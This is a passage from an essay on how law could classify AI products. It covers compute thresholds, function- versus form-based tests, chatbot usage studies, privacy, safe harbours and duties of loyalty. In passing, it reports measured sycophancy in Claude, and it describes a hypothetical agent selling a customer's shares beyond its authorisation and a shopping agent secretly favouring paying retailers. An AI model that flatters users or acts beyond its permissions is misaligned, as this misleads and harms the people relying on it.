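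Models below the threshold are not frontier models under SB 53, so the law does not require release reports for them, however capable they are. Anthropic may still have duties under the law, because "most" implies that some of its models could be above the threshold, and training even one such model would make the company a frontier developer.

Anthropic called a training threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the lower figure might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. The recommendation is somewhat more credible because it could add to Anthropic's own duties.

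Computing used to be a better proxy for a model's capability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, when the EU was drafting the Act, the first stage of training used 90 to 99 percent of a model's total training computing, and more computing reliably produced a more capable model. Developers now gain much of a model's ability in other ways, such as training it on a stronger model's output, and regulators often do not count the computing these methods use.

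Efficiency gains also make any fixed threshold less useful over time. Suppose the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and would fall below the EU threshold in three.

A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, many of them far behind the best models of that year. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold. Raising it would let more efficient models escape, while lowering it, as Anthropic suggests, would bring in more models that pose little risk.

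#### What a threshold is good for

Compute thresholds are most defensible in a limited role. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them to identify models that deserve a closer look. Developers of those models could, for example, be required to notify a regulator and test the model. The test results would then help determine which safeguards the model needs. The paper also recommends updating thresholds and combining them with other measures.

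For that purpose, counting operations has practical advantages. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained. The calculation takes little effort, and a regulator can check the result against records of chips and cloud services. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies that cannot afford such a training run.

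AI companies usually keep their computing figures secret, which is why outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's before it disclosed them. A threshold is therefore easy to check only if the regulator can demand the records. The disclosure also weakens the case for SB 53's threshold more than the case for the EU's, because the Commission can designate a powerful model that took little computing to train, while California's legislature would have to change the law to cover one.

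Other technical measures also have gaps. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss reflects capability more closely than a count of operations does, but Kaplan points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

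SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

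## Arguments for each kind of test and proposals to combine them

Legislators who set computing thresholds worry about dangerous models, but they use the number of operations as a proxy because operations are easy to count. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls it a "governance misspecification problem" when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails. Labels, licences and legal structures are proxies too. Supporters of function-based tests don't want legal classification to depend on them, while supporters of form-based tests think that doing without them would be worse.

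### The case for looking at function

The argument for function-based tests has three steps:

1. Products that pose the same risk should carry the same duties.
2. A company can cheaply change a label without changing the risk.
3. If duties depend on the label, companies will therefore change the label and keep the risk.

The economist Robert Merton made an influential argument for this view in finance in *A Functional Perspective of Financial Intermediation* (1995). He argued that the functions of a financial system, such as moving money, pooling savings and managing risk, change much less over time than the institutions that perform them. A rule about function should therefore also last longer. An investor can bet on the same share index through a fund, a futures contract or a swap, and if different rules apply to each, the rules may affect only which one the investor buys.

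Two products with the same function can carry different risks if they are labeled differently, as with medicines. This is a problem for the demand for equal duties. For example, a user who believes that an AI companion is a therapist may stop looking for other help.

Changing a label is not always cheap. In *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), the tax scholar Victor Fleischer defined regulatory arbitrage as exploiting the gap between a deal's economic substance and its legal treatment. He wrote that it is limited by constraints such as transaction costs, anti-avoidance law, professional reputation and politics. A bank that wants a different legal status may need new subsidiaries and contracts. Software companies face much lower costs, as Earkick showed when it stopped calling its chatbot a counselor. Their main remaining cost is potential lost revenue, since a company that stops mentioning depression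 may lose the chance to be paid by insurers.

Companies also evade function-based tests. Sweepstakes casinos kept their games but added free coins, which removed one element of a functional definition. Duncan Kennedy's *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976) offers an explanation. A precise rule shows people who want to behave badly exactly how far they can go, whereas a vague standard leaves them unsure. If he is right, precise tests are easier to evade, whether they concern form or function. A vague test of presentation, such as Utah's reasonable-person test for chatbots, is hard to escape by rewording an advertisement.

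The argument for function-based tests is strongest against form-based tests that depend on precise wording, especially for software, where a company can change the wording in an afternoon.

### The case for looking at form

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. People must be able to know their duties before they act.
2. Function is expensive to prove.
3. A general-purpose model performs every function a little, so function-based tests would put it in every category.

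Kennedy discussed the age at which a person can make a binding contract. If the aim is to protect immature people, a limit of 21 excludes many mature people under 21 and admits many immature people over it, but anyone can apply it. Developers can design a model to meet a test's criteria only if those criteria are published. According to ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier AI models on unspecified criteria.

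In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow compared the two mainly by cost. He defined a rule as a law whose content officials settle before people act, and a standard as one whose content a court settles afterwards. A rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more each time someone asks a lawyer what it means or a judge applies it. Rules therefore tend to be better when the conduct is common and similar from case to case, and standards when it is rare or varied.

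Huge numbers of people ask chatbots much the same questions about the same index funds, which favours a rule. But AI products change every few months, so a carefully researched rule may be out of date before it has been used enough to justify the work of writing it.

Supporters of function-based tests can reply to the argument about advance notice that regulators can publish examples, as the FDA did for relaxation and anxiety software, or write a numerical rule about function. Certainty for developers also may not help users much, since users can't tell from the name "money coach" which protections come with it.

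The cost of proof is a harder problem, because experts can disagree even when they have all the evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians judging whether the company's models gave desirable answers about mental health agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. A legislature could still put the burden of proof on the company, which has the records and can usually gather evidence more cheaply than a regulator.

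A Texas bill illustrates the worry that function-based tests reach too far. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, loans and other services. It defined "decision" so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed a plan and an assessment, because an algorithm determined who saw the advertisement.

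The best approach is to apply rules to each of a product's activities instead of fitting the whole product into one category. A pharmacist follows pharmacy law at work and traffic law on the drive home. Similarly, the plain chatbot could need a crisis protocol when a user mentions suicide, but no special measures when the same user asks for a recipe. This approach leaves open how much of an activity is enough to trigger the rules for it.

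### What chatbot companies can measure

When Kennedy and Kaplow wrote, regulators generally had to survey people or wait for complaints to learn how they used a product. Chatbot companies now often have a record of each conversation, and an AI model can sort millions of these records by subject.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied how people use ChatGPT with a representative sample. Invezz's *ChatGPT is now used more for personal tasks than work study finds* (2025) reports that the sample contained 1.5 million conversations and that 73 percent of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. In *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, on the blog forklightning, David Deming, one of the researchers, contrasted the results with a Harvard Business Review article that had used posts in online forums to name therapy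 and companionship as the top use of generative AI. The corresponding category accounted for 1.9 percent of messages in the ChatGPT data.

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of its chatbot Copilot, found that health was the leading topic on phones at every hour of the day. On desktop computers, people treated Copilot more as a work tool, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot is getting personal* (2025). Copilot therefore had different functions on different devices under the same name, so a test based on its label could not tell them apart.

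*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) looked only at conversations about health. Nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions, and one in seven of those were about someone else, such as a child or parent. The researchers suspect that some general questions were personal too. Someone who asks what high cholesterol means may have just received a test result.

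Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Some said they turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) counts both messages and users.

| Study | Sample | Main shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations | Practical guidance 28.3% of messages; relationships and personal reflection 1.9% |
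| Costa-Gomes and colleagues, all topics | 37.5 million Copilot conversations, January–September 2025 | Health is the leading topic on phones |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues, health only | More than 500,000 Copilot conversations, January 2026 | General information 40.7%; symptoms 10.9%; conditions 8.0%; emotional wellbeing 3.9% |
| Anthropic | 1 million Claude conversations, March–April 2026, cut to about 639,000 to count each user once | Personal guidance about 6%, of which health 27%, career 26%, relationships 12% and finance 11% |
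| OpenAI | Anonymised ChatGPT messages | Healthcare more than 5% of messages, but one in four weekly users |

The last row shows why the unit matters. Healthcare is clearly not ChatGPT's main use, but a law based on the number of people using ChatGPT for healthcare would cover about 200 million a week, out of the 800 million users OpenAI had at the time.

#### From a small share to a number of people

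OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. By December 2026 the service had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. If the share has stayed the same:

1,200,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,800,000 people a week

The share may well have changed, since both the models and the users have. Rare behaviour is also hard to measure. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 90 percent of these people and wrongly flags just 1 percent of everyone else:

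(0.9 × 1.8 million) + (0.01 × 1,198.2 million) ≈ 1.6 million + 12.0 million = 13.6 million people

Only about 12 percent of the people it flagged would be attached to the chatbot. The measured share would be 1.1 percent, more than seven times the true share. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

A regulator who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the total, but can't tell which users were flagged by mistake. Usage data is therefore better for classifying products than for deciding how to treat a particular user.

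#### The privacy objection

A test based on actual use gives companies a reason, and perhaps a duty, to analyse conversations that people consider private. Users may be less frank about debt or depression if they know that a regulator receives the results. Stored classifications could also leak or be used as evidence in a divorce case.

The existing studies reduce these risks. Microsoft removed identifying details and had a model summarise each conversation, and no researcher read the originals. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR studied how people use Claude. The teams chose their own questions but saw only categories and percentages, and Imperial College London audited the privacy protections.

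Privacy protections make usage figures harder to check. Anthropic found that a poorly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. It also called the pilot slow and resource-intensive. A regulator would have the same difficulty checking figures from a company that has much more to lose from an unfavorable result. Developers may receive no usage records from models that people download and run on their own computers.

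Legal tests can also create bad incentives. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a model's dangerous properties triggered regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for them. Likewise, if a usage test made a chatbot a medical device once 5 percent of its users discussed depression, its developer might stop counting those users. To prevent this, the law would have to require every company above a certain size to measure use, whatever the results.

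Overall, AI strengthens the case for function-based tests over form-based ones, because companies can now use it to estimate actual use cheaply and at scale. But it does not help at launch, when there is no usage to measure.

### The four offerings under three tests

The table below applies each kind of test to the running example. It simplifies US law and treats every regulated category as if it used the same kind of test. General laws on fraud, negligence and defective products could apply in every case.

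| Offering | Label test | Stated-purpose test | Actual-use test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | General software. No special duties | General assistant. No special duties if its marketing avoids regulated uses | Adviser or therapist in some conversations. Suitable advice, disclosure of conflicts and a crisis protocol |
| Money coach | "Coach" is not a restricted title. No special duties | Budgeting tool. No adviser's duties | Adviser, if it regularly recommends securities. Loyalty, care, disclosure and records |
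| Brokerage agent | "Agent" is not a restricted title here. Only the broker that holds the account has special duties | Tool for carrying out instructions. Only the account's broker has special duties | Adviser and perhaps broker. Best-interest advice, supervision and order records |
| Companion | "Companion" is not a restricted title. No special duties | Wellness product with no device duties, or, if sold as "therapy for depression", a device that needs FDA review and harm reports | Therapy provider and medical device. Clinical evidence, professional oversight, a crisis protocol and harm reports |

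The label test protects none of these users, because none of the developers chose a restricted name. The actual-use test gives the most protection, but some of it comes too late. If a regulator discovers after a year that people use the companion as a therapist, it can no longer review the product before sale.

### Mixed designs

#### A presumption that usage data can rebut

A regulator could classify a product by its marketing at launch and let either side challenge that classification later with evidence of use. Suppose the companion goes on sale as "a friend for stressful days", and the regulator presumes that it is a wellness product. Six months later, in a random sample of 10,000 conversations, 30 percent consist of therapy exercises for depression. The margin of sampling error is only about 0.9 percentage points, so chance can't explain the result. Unless the classifier that labeled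 the conversations is badly wrong, the presumption fails and the maker takes on a device manufacturer's duties.

The presumption could also help a company. If the company overreached by mentioning anxiety in an advertisement, it could show that almost nobody used the product for that purpose.

Legislators would have to choose a threshold, and one based only on the share of users who use a product for a given purpose would be a poor choice. If 2 percent of a popular chatbot's users turn to it for depression, it may affect far more patients than a small app that 30 percent of users turn to for depression. A test could set thresholds for both the share and the number of users, and count a product that meets either one.

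Lawmakers would also need to plan the transition. Ning and Ding cite research in which people suffered measurable distress after losing a companion robot. Taking a companion away from depressed users while its maker ran a trial could hurt the people the law was meant to protect, so a grace period with a crisis protocol would probably be better than an immediate ban.

#### Duties that follow the activity

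The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a bill that takes this approach, US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which covers consumer AI agents. Users would have to authorise an agent's actions within a defined scope and could withdraw their permission. The agent would also have to keep records of what it does.

This would help the brokerage agent's customer. If the customer had authorised only purchases, the agent would not be allowed to sell their remaining shares in response to a message about lost savings. If it sold them anyway, the record would show the sale and the lack of permission, and nobody would first need to decide whether the developer is a broker.

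As described, though, these duties concern only permission, so a customer who had authorised all trades could still lose money through a foolish sale that complied with the bill. Activity-based duties also work best for distinct events such as an order or a payment. They are harder to apply to advice, because a conversation can drift from general information to a personal recommendation without any obvious moment when the duty should begin.

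#### Safe harbours with conditions

A safe harbour attaches a precise rule to a vague standard. Its conditions determine how well it protects users. Texas required little more than a disclaimer from legal software, whereas the SEC staff's April 2026 statement restricts what a crypto interface does and how its provider earns money.

A safe harbour for the money coach could let it discuss budgets, debts and general types of investment, as long as it did not recommend particular securities or take payment from companies whose products it mentioned. Its developer would also have to test its answers regularly and send the results to a regulator. If the user asked which of two funds to sell, the coach could compare their fees and suggest a registered adviser.

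That would prevent some good advice as well as bad. A coach that recognised a terrible fund in the user's account might not be allowed to tell them to sell it, and someone who has just lost half their savings may not be able to afford an adviser. The regulator could allow warnings about high fees, but each exception would make the list longer and easier to exploit.

#### Duties of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers owe their clients special duties because clients have to trust them with sensitive information and can't easily check their work. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin proposed that online companies that collect personal data should owe their users similar but narrower duties. These "information fiduciaries" would have to act with care, keep confidences and not betray their users. Balkin also argued that these duties fit the First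 Amendment, because the law already limits what professionals may do with clients' information.

A duty of loyalty would bar the plain chatbot's developer from secretly taking payment to recommend a particular fund, even if the developer were not an investment adviser. The Regulatory Review gives a similar example of a shopping agent whose hidden instructions favour retailers that share revenue with its developer. It also summarises work by Christina Lee, who calls developers with this kind of influence "shadow principals". Lee argues that they fall outside the existing categories of agency law and that courts should adapt the duty of loyalty to cover them.

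Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a company can't easily be loyal to its users when it profits by collecting data and holding people's attention. They also feared that the idea would distract from stronger reforms, such as action against the companies' market power. Balkin replied that directors must obey the law while they pursue profits, so a legal duty to users would come first. That seems legally right, but a company might still interpret a vague duty as narrowly as it could.

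The conflict is probably smaller for a chatbot that charges a subscription than for one that sells advertising, but it doesn't disappear. Flattery may keep subscribers coming back even if it is bad for them. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable, in 9 percent of conversations about personal guidance and 25 percent of those about relationships. It used the findings to train later models, which were less sycophantic. Anyone drafting a duty of loyalty would need to specify whether flattery counts as a betrayal.

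Ning and Ding also base duties on relationships. They would score a machine on its computing, physical, social and thinking roles, and impose duties of care on the makers and deployers of machines with at least a moderate social role. They would also give such machines limited rights, including protection against arbitrary deactivation. That protection seems to go to the wrong party. If the concern is a user's distress, the law could require the company to notify the user before switching off the machine.

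#### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would aim the main rules for frontier AI at large developers and put less emphasis on individual models and uses. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms build frontier systems.

They compare these firms to banks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Some AI risks also come from the company and not from any single model:

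- a spy steals an important training method;
- an employee sabotages the company's safety systems;
- dozens of small models, none of which exceeds a computing threshold, work together on a dangerous task.

A company-based law could also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Covered developers could report regularly on major new capabilities and on the tests they had run, however they divided their products.

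The spending test is form-based, because it depends on a company's accounts, not on what its model does, but it is much harder to evade than a label. A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that labour and banking law already have ways to treat related companies as one. With so few firms at the frontier, an artificial split would also be easy to notice.

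Under-inclusion is a more serious objection. Rules for the biggest spenders will miss any small developers whose models can help people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer, but they think the largest developers would still need their own rules.

ARI reported in August 2026 that three states had passed laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation. A Lawfare article proposes that all frontier developers belong to a self-regulatory organisation, much as brokers belong to FINRA. The organisation's rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body.

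Suppose the developer of the model behind the four offerings spends $3 billion a year on research, while a start-up that rents the model to build the companion spends $5 million. The spending test would cover only the developer. The companion's users might benefit from the developer's safety testing, but the spending test would not determine whether the start-up needs a clinical trial or a licensed therapist. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not offer company-based regulation as the only kind of AI regulation, so a regulator would still have to classify the companion.
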